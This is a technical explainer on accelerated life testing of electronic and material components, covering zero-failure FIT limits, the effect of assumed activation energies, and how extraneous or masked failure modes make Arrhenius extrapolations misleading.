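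The 30 units tested at 10 °C provide the only direct evidence about the operating temperature, and this evidence doesn't depend on the Arrhenius model. Since none of them failed, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 9.5% of devices fail by 5,000 hours at 10 °C. This would rule out a serious problem that occurs only in the cold, but it is a weak check on the extrapolation. If devices failed as often at 10 °C as at 40 °C, with 10% failing in 5,000 hours, a group of 30 would still have no failures about 4% of the time. The test also provides no direct evidence about failures between 5,000 and 30,000 hours.

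### When no units fail

Many semiconductor qualification tests end with no failures. The JEDEC standard for qualifying integrated circuits, for example, calls for 77 devices from each of three production lots to run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Such a test gives no failure times to fit and is usually run at only one temperature, so engineers cannot estimate an activation energy from it. They instead assume a value and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

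The calculation also assumes that the hazard rate is constant. If it is λ per hour on test, the probability that n devices all survive t hours is exp(−λnt). The upper limit is the value of λ at which this probability has fallen to 1 − confidence, because any higher rate would make a test without failures less likely still. Dividing by the AF converts the limit to use conditions:

upper limit on λ in use = −ln(1 − confidence)/(n × t × AF).

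The numerator is 0.916 for a 60% limit and 3.00 for a 95% limit. Semiconductor makers usually state the result in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours.

Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* sets out a chip maker's version of the method. The company tests at 125 °C or an equivalent temperature, assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV and converts the results to 55 °C. For 231 devices and 1,000 hours, the steps are as follows:

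device-hours on test = 231 × 1,000 = 231,000

AF = exp[0.7 × 11,605 × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] = 78

60% limit = 0.916/(231,000 × 78) = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 51 FIT.

At that rate, about 0.4% of devices would fail in ten years. The 95% limit is 167 FIT. If one device had failed, the 60% limit would be about 113 FIT, because the numerator in NIST's table rises from 0.916 to 2.02.

A limit of 51 FIT is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate that 51 devices will fail per billion device-hours. When no devices fail in the test, the limit depends only on the number of device-hours, the AF and the chosen confidence level. Testing 2,310 devices without a failure would give a limit of 5.1 FIT for the same product. For this reason, Analog Devices warns that its method gives "artificially high FIT rates" when samples are small.

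The limit also depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. In the NASA presentation *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, Chen (2023) calculates limits for the same 231 devices at the test conditions, where the AF is 1. The table below combines those limits with two assumed activation energies.

| Assumption about the failure mechanism | AF from 125 °C to 55 °C | 60% limit at 55 °C (FIT) | 95% limit at 55 °C (FIT) |
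|---|---|---|---|
| Ea = 0.7 eV | 78 | 51 | 167 |
| Ea = 0.4 eV | 12 | 330 | 1,080 |
| Heat has no effect | 1 | 3,967 | 12,968 |

If the devices have a defect that temperature does not affect, 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to only 1,000 hours of service, or six weeks, for that defect. A failure rate of 3,967 FIT would cause about 29% of the devices to fail within ten years, yet the test would have a 40% chance of ending without a failure. The advertised limit of 51 FIT therefore applies only to mechanisms that heat accelerates by a factor of at least 78. This includes a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, since its AF is about 500, well above 78.

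If several mechanisms are active, the test puts an upper limit only on their combined failure rate at 125 °C. It doesn't measure each mechanism's share of that rate, so the upper limit on the total rate in use has to be calculated with the smallest acceleration factor (AF) among them. Engineers need separate information about each mechanism to set a tighter limit.

Chen gives another example of how much the reliability estimate depends on the assumed activation energy. In a test of 45 devices, all survive 1,000 hours at 125 °C. We can then conclude, with 90% confidence, that at least half of such devices would survive ten years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.3 eV, or at least 94% if it is 0.7 eV.

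The assumption of a constant hazard rate can also fail. NIST explains that, under this assumption, running one unit for 1,000 hours is equivalent to running ten units for 100 hours each. An engineer could test 2,310 devices for 100 hours and still report 51 FIT. But with an AF of 78, that test would cover less than one year of service, so it would not show whether devices wear out in their fifth year.

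Even the 1,000-hour test covers only about nine years at 55 °C. If there are no failures, the upper limit, at 60% confidence, on the share of devices that fail within those nine years is 0.4%, whatever the shape of the life distribution. Beyond nine years the limit depends on the shape. By 18 years it would be 0.8% with a constant hazard rate, but 3.1% for a Weibull distribution with β = 3. Chen notes that the constant-rate figure remains an upper bound if the true failure rate is falling. That bound does not apply to wear-out, when the failure rate rises.

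A single FIT value can be misleading for a product that wears out. In the model fitted to Device-A, for example, the average failure rate at 10 °C is about 90 FIT over the first 10,000 hours and about 1,100 FIT over the next 20,000.

Chen quotes the JEDEC standard's statement that the test duration is generally acceptable for qualification but does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime required for a particular use, which depends on the failure mechanisms and the environment.

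### Errors outside the confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval describes sampling error. If experimenters repeated the test many times with new devices from the same population, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, provided the model is correct. Device-A's intervals do not account for the possibility that lives are not lognormal, that σ changes with temperature, or that the Arrhenius line bends between 40 °C and 10 °C.

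The choice of life distribution alone makes a considerable difference. Fitting a Weibull distribution to the same failure times gives a shape parameter of about 1.4 and an activation energy of 0.64 eV, almost the same as before. The predictions for 10 °C are less similar:

| Age at 10 °C | Share failed, lognormal model | Share failed, Weibull model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| 30,000 hours | 2.3% | 3.5% |

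The two models' predictions differ by a factor of eight at 10,000 hours because that age lies in the early tail of the distribution. It corresponds to about 850 hours at 40 °C, and the first failure at that temperature occurred at 1,298 hours. The observed results are about seven times as probable under the best lognormal model as under the best Weibull model. This favours the lognormal, but not by enough to exclude the Weibull. An engineer with no physical reason to prefer either model should report both predictions.

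The form of the stress model can also be wrong. NIST points out that some mechanisms operate only above a threshold stress. If Device-A's failures came from a mechanism that stopped below 20 °C, the Arrhenius line would predict failures at 10 °C that would never happen. A more flexible curve does not reliably fix this, because it can fit the test data better and still extrapolate badly.

Testing more units reduces only the sampling error. Running 23,100 devices without a failure would lower the 60% limit from 51 FIT to 0.5 FIT if the activation energy is 0.7 eV. But if the mechanism that matters in service has an activation energy of 0.4 eV, its limit would be 3.3 FIT, and the reported figure would still be too low by a factor of six and a half.

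## How a change of failure mechanism misleads the extrapolation

If the failure mechanism changes between test stress and use conditions, engineers can make two errors. They may count an *extraneous failure mode*, which appears at test stress but would not occur in use. Or they may overlook a *masked failure mode*, which matters in use but goes unseen in the test because another mode makes the units fail first. Either error usually makes the product look more durable than it is.

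### Extraneous failure modes

Failures that occur only at the highest test stress make a product look more reliable if engineers estimate the activation energy from the test itself. If they instead test at one stress level and take the activation energy from a handbook, extra failures make the product look less reliable.

Suppose a component ages through a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.6 eV, and engineers test it at 100, 120 and 140 °C to predict its median life at 50 °C. At 140 °C a plastic part inside softens, which makes most of the components fail long before they would have failed from ordinary ageing.

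| Temperature | Median life from ageing alone (hours) | Median life on test (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 820 | 300 |
| 120 °C | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| 100 °C | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 °C (use) | 89,700 | – |

A least-squares line through the three log medians has a slope of 0.93 eV instead of 0.6 eV, because the short lives at 140 °C pull down the hot end of the line and so raise the cold end. At 50 °C the line gives a median life of about 515,000 hours, or 59 years, but the true median is 10 years. The two cooler tests alone would have given the right answer. An engineer who tested only at 140 °C and assumed 0.6 eV would have multiplied 300 hours by an AF of 109 and predicted 33,000 hours, about a third of the true life.

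The error grows with the distance extrapolated. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, describes a test of a new type of integrated circuit, with 50 devices at each of 150, 175, 200, 250 and 300 °C. Devices failed only at 250 and 300 °C, but the engineers needed the life distribution at 100 °C. On the 1/T scale, 100 °C is 4.6 times as far from 250 °C as 300 °C is. If an extraneous mode had halved the median life at 300 °C, the slope between the two hottest levels would have risen by 0.36 eV, and the predicted life at 100 °C would have been about 24 times too long.

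The 150 devices that survived at the lower temperatures would have been little help, because censored units can show that a predicted lifetime is too short but cannot show that it is too long.

The risk is greatest when testers raise the stress until every sample fails. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) warns that such tests are very likely to induce an irrelevant failure mode.

### Masked failure modes

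A masked mode is harder to deal with because the test may not reveal that anything is missing. In a second invented example, a device that will operate at 40 °C has two independent failure mechanisms. Mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and a median life of 1,000 hours at 150 °C. Mechanism B has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and a median life of 20,000 hours at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Median life if only A acted (hours) | Median life if only B acted (hours) |
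|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 290 | 13,800 |
| 150 °C | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 130 °C | 3,900 | 30,100 |
| 93 °C | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| 40 °C (use) | 15,300,000 | 360,000 |

If engineers test at 130, 150 and 170 °C, almost all the failures they see will come from A. The log medians will fall on a nearly perfect Arrhenius line, and the third temperature, included to check for curvature, will reveal almost none. Extrapolating the line to 40 °C gives a median life of 15.3 million hours, or about 1,700 years. But cooling the device from 150 to 40 °C lengthens life under A by a factor of 15,000 and life under B by a factor of only 18. The two mechanisms are equally fast near 93 °C, and below that temperature B causes most failures. The true median life at 40 °C is about 360,000 hours, so the prediction is too long by a factor of about 42.

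A median of 360,000 hours is 41 years, but some devices will fail much earlier. If lives under each mechanism are lognormal with σ = 1, 1% of the devices will fail by B within four years, while the engineers' line, with the same σ, would put the 1% life at 170 years.

At 40 °C, mechanism A is effectively an extraneous mode, since hardly any device would live long enough to fail from it. The two errors often occur together. Failures on test come from a mode that customers would rarely see, and they hide the mode that would cause failures in service.

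How easily engineers can detect B depends on the shape of the life distributions. Suppose the engineers test 20 devices at each of the three temperatures until all 60 have failed. If both hazard rates are constant, B will cause about four of the failures, and a careful engineer could find them by opening the failed devices. If both mechanisms are wear-out processes with a Weibull shape parameter of 3, the expected number of B failures is about 0.05, because with such steep wear-out hardly any device reaches the age at which B becomes dangerous.

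Two of the expensive failures that Meeker lists followed reassuring tests. AT&T introduced a radically new lead-acid battery in 1972, with a predicted life of 70 years based on an accelerated test, and installed hundreds of thousands of them during the decade. Problems began in 1978, and a large proportion of the batteries had to be replaced. General Electric stopped accelerated testing of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures. The first compressor failed after a year and a half. By 1987 more than a million were in service, and nearly all of them would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. Meeker does not name the failure mechanism in either case, so neither proves that a masked mode was to blame. The compressor test may have been too short.

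### Why the line is too optimistic in both directions

The two invented examples are instances of a general result. Independent mechanisms each have to spare a unit for it to survive, so their survival functions multiply and their hazard rates add:

h(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + ...

Here x is the scale on which engineers plot the stress, which is 1/T for the Arrhenius model and log voltage for the inverse power law. Suppose that the log hazard of each mechanism at a given age is a straight line in x:

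ln hᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢx.

Let wᵢ = hᵢ/h be the share of the total hazard that comes from mechanism i. Differentiating the log of the total hazard gives

d(ln h)/dx = Σ wᵢbᵢ,

which is the average of the individual slopes, weighted by share. A second differentiation has to allow for the change in the shares themselves, since a mechanism with a larger slope than average gains share as x increases. The result is

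d²(ln h)/dx² = Σ wᵢbᵢ² − (Σ wᵢbᵢ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the slopes, again weighted by share. A variance cannot be negative, so the log of the total hazard is *convex* in x, meaning it curves upwards. It is straight only if every active mechanism has the same slope.

A straight line through two points on a convex curve lies above the curve between the points and below it everywhere else. A line fitted to two test levels therefore slightly overstates the hazard between them and understates it both at use conditions and at stresses above the test range. Adding test levels does not remove the problem, because a least-squares line fitted to several points exactly on the curve crosses it twice within the tested range and still runs below it outside that range.

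For temperature, the weighted average of the slopes is the activation energy an engineer would measure at that point on the curve. If the device with mechanisms A and B has constant hazard rates, this apparent activation energy is 0.97 eV at 150 °C, 0.65 eV where the mechanisms cross and 0.32 eV at 40 °C. The next table compares the device's true median life with the life predicted by a line through the medians at 130 and 170 °C, which include all failures, whatever their cause.

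| Temperature | True median life (hours) | Median life from the line (hours) | Line divided by true life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 °C | 20.3 | 22.1 | 1.09 |
| 150 °C | 952 | 933 | 0.98 |
| 40 °C | 352,000 | 9,800,000 | 28 |

At 150 °C, in the middle of the tested range, the line is wrong by 2%, which no affordable test would detect. At 40 °C it is wrong by a factor of 28, even with the few B failures included in the fit. Without them, the error is a factor of 42.

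The proof covers Weibull lives at any fixed age, provided that each mechanism keeps the same shape parameter at every stress and its log scale parameter is linear in x. It does not cover lognormal lives exactly, because the log hazard of a single lognormal mechanism is already curved in x. The overall pattern for the lognormal is still the same. Well away from the crossing, the median life is close to that of the faster mechanism, so a plot of log life against x looks like two straight lines joined at a bend, and extending either line past the bend overestimates life.

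The argument also applies when two chemical reactions contribute to the same damage and their rates add. Escobar and Meeker analyse a case in which each reaction follows the Arrhenius model with its own activation energy and slows as its reactants run out. Unless temperature speeds up both reactions equally, the total damage does not follow the Arrhenius model. There is then no single AF either, because the balance between the reactions depends on how far each has progressed as well as on the temperature. Escobar and Meeker conclude that a useful extrapolation generally requires an adequate model of each important reaction.

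### When the steps follow one another

The curve bends the other way if a unit fails only after several steps in series. In the adhesive described earlier, moisture had to seep in before it could attack the bond. The steps' times add up, rather than their rates, and the slowest step limits the process.

Now suppose A and B are consecutive steps, with the same activation energies and median times as before. At 150 °C the unit spends about 1,000 hours on step A and 20,000 hours on step B, so B controls the total. At 40 °C, step A takes 15.3 million hours and step B takes 360,000, so A controls it. A line through the total times at 130 and 170 °C has a slope of 0.34 eV and predicts about 560,000 hours at 40 °C. The true total is about 15.6 million hours.

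This time the prediction is too short by a factor of 28, exactly the factor by which it was too long when the mechanisms competed. The factors match because the log of the total time for two steps in series and the log of the life under two competing mechanisms always add up to a straight line in x. The two curves therefore deviate from their fitted lines by equal amounts in opposite directions.

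An engineer who underestimates life by this much may reject a good product or pay for a more durable material than the job needs, but customers are unlikely to be harmed. It is dangerous to assume without evidence that a process is of this safer kind, because both curves look straight over a narrow range of temperature. Engineers could justify a straight line if a single step limited the rate at every temperature of interest, but they can rarely confirm this.

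### Insulation tested at too high a voltage

Escobar and Meeker describe a life test of mylar-polyurethane insulation for high-performance electromagnets. Kalkanis and Rosso, who published the original data in 1989, measured the time to electrical breakdown at voltage stresses of 100.3, 122.4, 157.1, 219.0 and 361.4 kilovolts per millimetre (kV/mm). The test was meant to estimate life at the design stress, which the analysts took to be 50 kV/mm.

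At the four lower voltage levels, log life fell roughly in a straight line against log voltage, consistent with the inverse power law. The results at the highest level, 361.4 kV/mm, did not fit that line, and the analysts left them out. Insulation engineers suggested that heat had probably built up in the material at that level, an effect that had not been important at the lower levels.

In a least-squares fit that weights the five stress levels equally, a tenfold reduction in life at the highest level, 361.4 kV/mm, multiplies the predicted life at 50 kV/mm by about five. Meeker fitted the inverse power law to these data with and without the highest level, and warns that new failure modes at high stress lead to "incorrectly optimistic conclusions" when analysts don't recognise them.

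Statisticians rightly distrust leaving out inconvenient data, and here experts suggested a plausible explanation only after the data had departed from the line. The reason for accepting it is that heating, a known physical process, could produce a departure in the observed direction. But removing the top level deals only with the extraneous mode that the experimenters happened to see. The four remaining levels span a range of only 2.2 to 1, and the design stress of 50 kV/mm is half the lowest test stress, so a masked mode could still take over between 100 and 50 kV/mm.

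### LEDs at high temperature and current

Engineers wanted to predict the life of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at 20 °C and 20 milliamps (mA). According to Meeker, they tested 50 LEDs at each of six combinations of higher temperature and current. Three groups ran at 30 mA, with temperatures of 61, 94 and 114 °C at the light-emitting junction, and three ran at 40 mA, with junction temperatures of 77, 110 and 130 °C.

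The analysts defined failure as a fall in light output to 60% of its initial value. No LED reached that point during the test, so they had to extrapolate in time as well as in stress. Light output fell roughly linearly with the square root of time, so they fitted a line to each LED's data and took the time at which the extended line reached 60% as that LED's failure time. They then fitted a lognormal model to these times, with an Arrhenius term for temperature and an inverse power term for current.

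Escobar and Meeker report that a new failure mode had appeared in the group tested at 130 °C and 40 mA, the most severe of the six combinations, and that the engineers' first attempts to include this group gave physically impossible estimates of life at use conditions. The final model used only the other five groups.

An impossible estimate is fairly lucky, because engineers then have to look for the error. If the new failure mode had been milder, the model might have given a life that was too long but still believable. A mode that appears only where temperature and current are both high can also be mistaken for an interaction between the two stresses. The misleading interaction described earlier came from related data.

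### Batteries that age faster in the cold

In lithium-ion batteries, heat speeds up one of the two main kinds of damage and slows the other. Waldmann and colleagues, in *Temperature dependent ageing mechanisms in Lithium-ion batteries* (2014), charged and discharged commercial cells at temperatures from −20 to 70 °C until each had lost more than 20% of its initial capacity. They used a current that would fill or empty a cell in about an hour.

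The Arrhenius plot of ageing rates had two branches that met at about 25 °C. Above that temperature, the cells aged faster at higher temperatures, and below it they aged faster at lower ones. The researchers took the aged cells apart and examined the electrodes with electron microscopes, X-rays and chemical analysis. In cells aged below 25 °C, the main cause of ageing was lithium plating, in which lithium builds up as metal on the negative electrode instead of entering it. In cells aged above 25 °C, the positive electrode had deteriorated, and a growing film of reaction products covered the negative one.

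This is stronger evidence than the insulation test because the researchers' examination found different damage on either side of the bend. In the insulation test, a departure from a straight line suggested a new mechanism, and engineers proposed a likely one.

A manufacturer that tested these cells only between 45 and 70 °C would see a normal Arrhenius line and could badly misjudge how they age in winter. An activation energy of 0.5 eV, for example, would imply that the cells age about six times more slowly at 0 °C than at 25 °C, when in fact they age faster. The convexity result covers this case because its derivation doesn't require the slopes to have the same sign. When one mechanism speeds up with heat and another with cold, the total aging rate has a minimum at an intermediate temperature.

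Kucinskis, Bozorgchenani and colleagues found in *Arrhenius plots for Li-ion battery ageing as a function of temperature, C-rate* that the temperature of that minimum depends on the charging and discharging current, the thickness and particle size of the negative electrode's coating, and how far the cell has already aged. Test temperatures that avoid a change of mechanism in new, gently charged cells may therefore not avoid it in older cells or in cells that drivers charge quickly.

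The mechanism can also change during the life of a single cell. Cloos, Langer and colleagues tested cells of a similar chemistry between 4 and 48 °C and found distinct regimes of capacity loss. They used electrical measurements and dismantled cells to link these regimes to different kinds of degradation. The effect of temperature on capacity loss changed with the kind of degradation, so an activation energy measured in the first few months of a test may not apply to the later stage that ends the battery's life.

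A failure mode can also appear only at an intermediate temperature. *Wrong Method*, in Electronic Design, describes a stack of pneumatic valves that failed in one particular way only under a certain level of random vibration between −20 and −30 °C. The valves worked well at all warmer and colder temperatures. Tests at the usual extremes of heat and cold would therefore have missed this failure mode, although it was not strictly a masked mode, since no more severe mode had caused the valves to fail first.

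### Polymers that have to last for decades

Rubber seals, gaskets and cable insulation often have to survive in air for decades. *Prediction of Elastomer Lifetime* (Gillen, Bernstein and Celina, 2017) describes the most common way to estimate how long they will last, which is to age samples in ovens and use the Arrhenius model to extrapolate to ordinary temperatures. A year in an oven may have to represent forty years in a power station.

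In *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction* (2005), Celina, Gillen and Assink reviewed studies of ageing polymers in which the activation energy changed with temperature, producing curved Arrhenius plots. They attributed the curvature to two competing processes and proposed a simple way to allow for it in predictions. They also noted that many earlier studies had not fully quantified the change in activation energy.

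Even a modest change in activation energy matters when the extrapolation is this long. Suppose that oven tests above 80 °C give an activation energy of 1.0 eV, but a second process with an energy of 0.7 eV takes over below 80 °C. A straight extrapolation to 25 °C would then overestimate life by a factor of six, so a seal predicted to last 60 years would last 10. The experimenters would miss the bend in the curve because they had no data below the temperature of their coolest oven.

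Engineers usually follow ageing through a bulk property such as strength or elongation. Sepe, in a talk on heat-ageing tests of plastics, points out that these tests assume the property changes only because of the mechanism under study, usually oxidation. But several mechanisms can contribute, and the analysis never separates them. Two samples that have both lost half their elongation, one at 130 °C and one at 70 °C, may have undergone different chemical reactions.

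More than a decade after the 2005 review, specialists had not agreed on a standard remedy. *Use limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026) examines the use of oven tests to justify the long-term operation of polymer components. It concludes that no single test method is valid for all materials, and that engineers should use Arrhenius extrapolation cautiously and support it with other methods.

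### Melting points and other physical boundaries

In the examples so far, one mechanism gradually overtakes another as the stress changes. A material can also change its physical state at a particular temperature, and then the old mechanism may stop or a new one may start within a few degrees.

The *glass transition* is the temperature range in which a hard, glassy polymer becomes soft and rubbery as its molecular chains become freer to move. Above it, the polymer is much less stiff, expands more when heated and usually lets moisture through more easily. If an epoxy softens at about 130 °C, a joint tested at 150 °C is rubbery, and its failures may have little in common with those at 60 °C. Melting is a more drastic change. The crystalline regions of polyethylene melt between about 105 and 135 °C, depending on the grade, so an ageing test at 140 °C measures how quickly the liquid polymer oxidises.

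Metals can change their behaviour well below their melting points. Escobar and Meeker note that in tests with repeated heating and cooling, the highest temperature can have an important effect once it exceeds 0.2 or 0.3 times the metal's melting point in kelvin. Copper melts at 1,358 K, so the upper of these two limits is about 407 K, or 134 °C. A test that heats a copper part to 150 °C in every cycle would exceed this limit, but service at up to 80 °C would not. Aluminium melts at 933 K, so the same limit is about 7 °C, and an aluminium part would be above it both on test and in most service. The simple Coffin–Manson model has no term for the highest temperature, so it would treat all these cases alike.

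The convexity result does not apply across such a boundary, because it assumes that each mechanism follows the same straight line at every stress. A mechanism that starts abruptly at a melting point does not follow that line below it. The error can then go in either direction. If the boundary falls between two test levels, the extra failures above it steepen the fitted line and make life in use look too long, as happened with the softened plastic part. If every test level is above the boundary and the product operates below it, the data may fit a straight line perfectly, but that line describes the material in a state it will never reach in use.

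## Keeping a test within one failure mechanism

Engineers can prevent many of these errors by finding out how a product fails before they choose the test levels. But Hu, Barker and colleagues (1993) complained in *Role of Failure-Mechanism Identification in Accelerated Testing* that engineers had often run accelerated tests without knowing the failure mechanism, or without checking that the test accelerated the same one that acts in normal use.

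### Listing the mechanisms before the test

The cheapest precaution is to write down every way in which the product could fail and the stress that drives each one. For integrated circuits, part of the list already exists. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) names five wear-out mechanisms that chip makers have to consider when they introduce a new manufacturing technology, and adds that there may be others. (JEDEC's August 2025 edition has since replaced it, so some of the 2018 details given here may have changed.)

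| Wear-out mechanism | What happens in the chip | What speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Electromigration | Current pushes metal atoms along a line until a gap opens | Current density and heat |
| Dielectric breakdown | A thin insulating layer gives way | Voltage and heat |
| Hot carrier injection | Fast electrons lodge in a transistor's insulation | Voltage and, in many designs, cold |
| Bias temperature instability | The voltage at which a transistor switches drifts | Voltage and heat |
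| Stress migration | Mechanical tension moves metal atoms and leaves voids | Moderate heat |

One high-temperature test cannot cover all the mechanisms on this list. JEDEC includes a separate low-temperature operating test for hot carrier damage. Stress migration needs some heat, but it is driven by tension that forms when materials shrink by different amounts as the chip cools after manufacture, and strong heating relaxes that tension. JEDEC warns that storage tests above 180 °C can suppress the mechanism. Using very high temperatures to save time can also introduce Kirkendall voiding, in which two metals in a joint diffuse into each other at different speeds and leave holes.

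Heat can even repair damage. Some of the leakage that makes a memory chip lose data disappears at high temperature, so JEDEC has manufacturers test data retention at room temperature as well as in an oven.

Leaving out a stress can mislead as badly as applying too much. The Electronic Design article that described the pneumatic valves also describes a car mirror with self-dimming glass and a built-in compass. The manufacturer compared a new design with the old one under vibration, heat, cold and electrical load, and the new design was far superior. The test laboratory later repeated the comparison without heat or cold so that it could train a large group outside the test chamber, and the new design did no better than the old one. The failure modes that depended on temperature no longer occurred, the mirrors lasted longer, and other failure modes appeared that were irrelevant to the product.

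The article recommends a meeting at which engineers answer the question "What can break the product?" in detail, and includes an exercise in finding at least 18 sources of stress for a plastic hinge. Such a meeting costs very little, but the engineers cannot list a mechanism that none of them has thought of. Even official lists differ, and according to a NASA workshop presentation by Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues, the car industry's standard for chips, AEC-Q100, includes a test for stress migration, while the corresponding US military specification does not.

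Engineers also need to know the temperatures at which the product's materials change state. A calorimeter can find the glass transition temperature or melting point of a plastic by measuring how much heat a few milligrams absorb as they warm. Absorbed water lowers the glass transition temperature of most epoxies, so a temperature limit measured on a dry sample may be too high for a humidity test.

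JEDEC advises against qualifying chips in an autoclave at 121 °C and 100% relative humidity, because condensation and pressure can cause damage that would not occur in the field. It prefers a test at 130 °C and 85% relative humidity, which is hotter but keeps the water as vapour.

### Finding the stress limits

In a step-stress test, engineers heat a few units to, say, 100 °C, hold them there, check that they still work, and repeat at 110 °C, 120 °C and so on. The *operating limit* is the level at which units stop working but recover when the stress falls, and the *destruct limit* is the level at which the damage is permanent. Engineers use HALT to find the same two limits for vibration and rapid temperature changes. ESCC, a European standards body, includes step-stress sequences for temperature and electrical power in its evaluation procedure for space components.

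The highest stress level in the life test has to stay below the operating limit, with a margin for variation between units. If five units stop working at temperatures between 155 and 170 °C, others from the same production line will probably stop below 155 °C. The margin lengthens the test. For a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C takes 3.3 times as long as one at 150 °C.

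A step-stress test can set the operating limit too low, because a unit that fails at 160 °C carries damage from all the earlier steps. A more serious problem is that the steps are too short to reveal slow failure processes. If a process takes 300 hours at 180 °C to break a connection, a ten-minute step at that temperature will not reveal it, but a 1,000-hour life test at 180 °C could fail the unit well below the measured limit. Staying below the operating limit is necessary, but it does not guarantee that units will fail by the same mechanism as in use.

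### Opening the failed units

The most direct evidence comes from taking failed units apart. For example, when a chip in a plastic package, joined to its leads by fine gold wires, develops an open circuit, electrical measurements show which connection has failed. X-rays can then reveal a broken wire, and an acoustic microscope can use ultrasound to show where layers inside the package have separated. Analog Devices' *How Do We Ensure Zero Failures During Qualification of Highly Complex Integrated Circuits* reports such separation after moisture tests. The analyst waits until after these examinations to dissolve the plastic with acid, cut through the suspect joint and examine it under an electron microscope.

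| What the analyst finds | Likely mechanism | Stress responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A row of holes between the gold wire and its aluminium pad | Kirkendall voiding | Long exposure to high temperature |
| An aluminium pad eaten away, with traces of chlorine | Corrosion | Moisture and voltage |
| A wire cracked near its joint, with the plastic loose around it | Fatigue | Repeated heating and cooling |
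| A gap in a metal line, with metal piled up further along | Electromigration | High current density |

All four are open circuits, so engineers should look inside units from every stress level to identify the failure mechanism. If the failures at 175 °C came from voiding and those at 125 °C from corrosion, a single Arrhenius line through both groups would be meaningless, however well it fitted.

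Each examination can take days and destroys the unit, so analysts are under pressure to open only a few. For requalification, JEDEC asks for the root cause of failures but requires analysis of only a representative sample. If a second mechanism causes 5% of the failures on test, an analyst who opens 20 failed units has a 36% chance of missing it. Opening 60 cuts that chance to about 5%.

Failed units also provide no evidence of a mechanism that has not yet had time to cause a failure. Engineers can partly compensate by opening some surviving units, especially from the lowest stress level, and looking for partly formed voids or early corrosion.

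Units returned from the field provide the best comparison for test failures. If most test failures are corroded pads and most returned units have cracked wires, the test is accelerating the wrong process. But a new product has no field returns, and the first ones come mostly from early defects. Wear-out failures that take eight years to develop will not appear among the returns for a two-year warranty. Engineers can instead use returns from an older, similar product, as long as no change in materials or construction affects the mechanism.

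JEDEC tells engineers to discount a failure whose cause is unrelated to the test conditions. This is sensible if a technician has dropped the device, but in a test that allows no failures, discounting a single one turns a fail into a pass, so engineers may be tempted to do it too readily. The decision should therefore rest on physical evidence from the device, and not only on a plausible explanation, as in the mylar insulation test.

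### Deciding whether a failure could happen in use

Once engineers know what caused a failure in a test, they still have to decide whether it would also happen in actual use. The company in Nelson's 1990 textbook evidently got this wrong. It spent heavily to remove a failure mode that, according to Escobar and Meeker, would never have occurred in use, so the redesign could not have made the product more reliable for customers.

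Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to study the root cause of each failure in a qualitative test and then assess whether it could occur in service, using a physical or chemical model if they have one. Suppose that in a HALT run on a product that never exceeds 70 °C in service, a plastic housing melts at 160 °C and a solder joint cracks after 200 temperature swings of 165 °C. The housing needs no change, because no length of service at 70 °C will melt it.

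The solder joint is different, because smaller swings can crack it too. With a Coffin–Manson exponent of 2, daily swings of 40 °C would take (165/40)² = 17 times as many cycles to do the same damage, or about 3,400 cycles over nine years. One HALT failure is too little evidence for a life prediction, but if the product has to last 15 years, the joint needs attention.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real weakness as an artefact of the test, which leaves customers to deal with the failures. When the evidence is unclear and the fix is cheap, changing the design may make more sense than paying for the analysis.

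### How far to extrapolate

Evans's rule of thumb, quoted earlier, is that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable and much larger ones are mostly imaginary. He added that the larger ones involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". According to Escobar and Meeker, he had argued in 1977 that needing an answer quickly and having no other method are not enough to justify an accelerated test.

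Industry regularly uses much larger factors:

| Test | Test and use conditions | Assumption | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive chip, operating | 125 °C to 87 °C | Ea = 0.7 eV | 8.6 |
| JEDEC chip, operating | 125 °C to 55 °C | Ea = 0.4 eV | 12 |
| JEDEC chip, operating | 125 °C to 55 °C | Ea = 0.7 eV | 79 |
| JEDEC memory, data retention | 125 °C to 55 °C | Ea = 1.1 eV | 939 |
| Electronic module, humidity | 85 °C and 85% humidity to 25 °C and 30% | Peck's relationship | 11,363 |

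The first row comes from Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile*, in which 1,393 hours of testing represent 12,000 hours of driving. The last row comes from an example in Quanterion's *Using Accelerated Life Testing to Assess Warranty Risk*, in which 25 newly designed modules each survived 2,000 hours of testing, or about twelve weeks. With an AF of 11,363, each module's test would be equivalent to about 2,600 years of service.

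There is a good argument for keeping the AF small, although Evans's limit of 10 is not derived from it or from anything else. With an AF of 10, a test that represents ten years of use lasts a year, so even a mechanism that the stress does not speed up has a year to appear. With an AF of 939 the test lasts less than four days, and with an AF of 11,363 it lasts under eight hours. As long as the stress does not slow a mechanism down, the test can overstate how long the units have withstood that mechanism by at most a factor equal to the AF.

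Higher stress sometimes slows a failure mechanism. Monolithic Power Systems puts activation energies for chips between −0.2 and 1.4 eV, depending on the mechanism. At −0.2 eV, where heat slows the mechanism, the 1,393 hours at 125 °C would represent only about 750 hours of driving instead of 12,000.

A large acceleration factor (AF) is easier to defend when it applies to a single, well-studied mechanism. JEDEC's AF of 939 applies to the escape of trapped charge from a memory cell's insulation, not to memory failures in general. Even there, an error of ±0.1 eV in the activation energy would change the AF to about 500 or 1,750, so a 100-hour bake might represent anywhere from 6 to 20 years of use. An AF of 79 for a mechanism with a well-measured activation energy is probably safer than an AF of 10 for a new, unstudied material.

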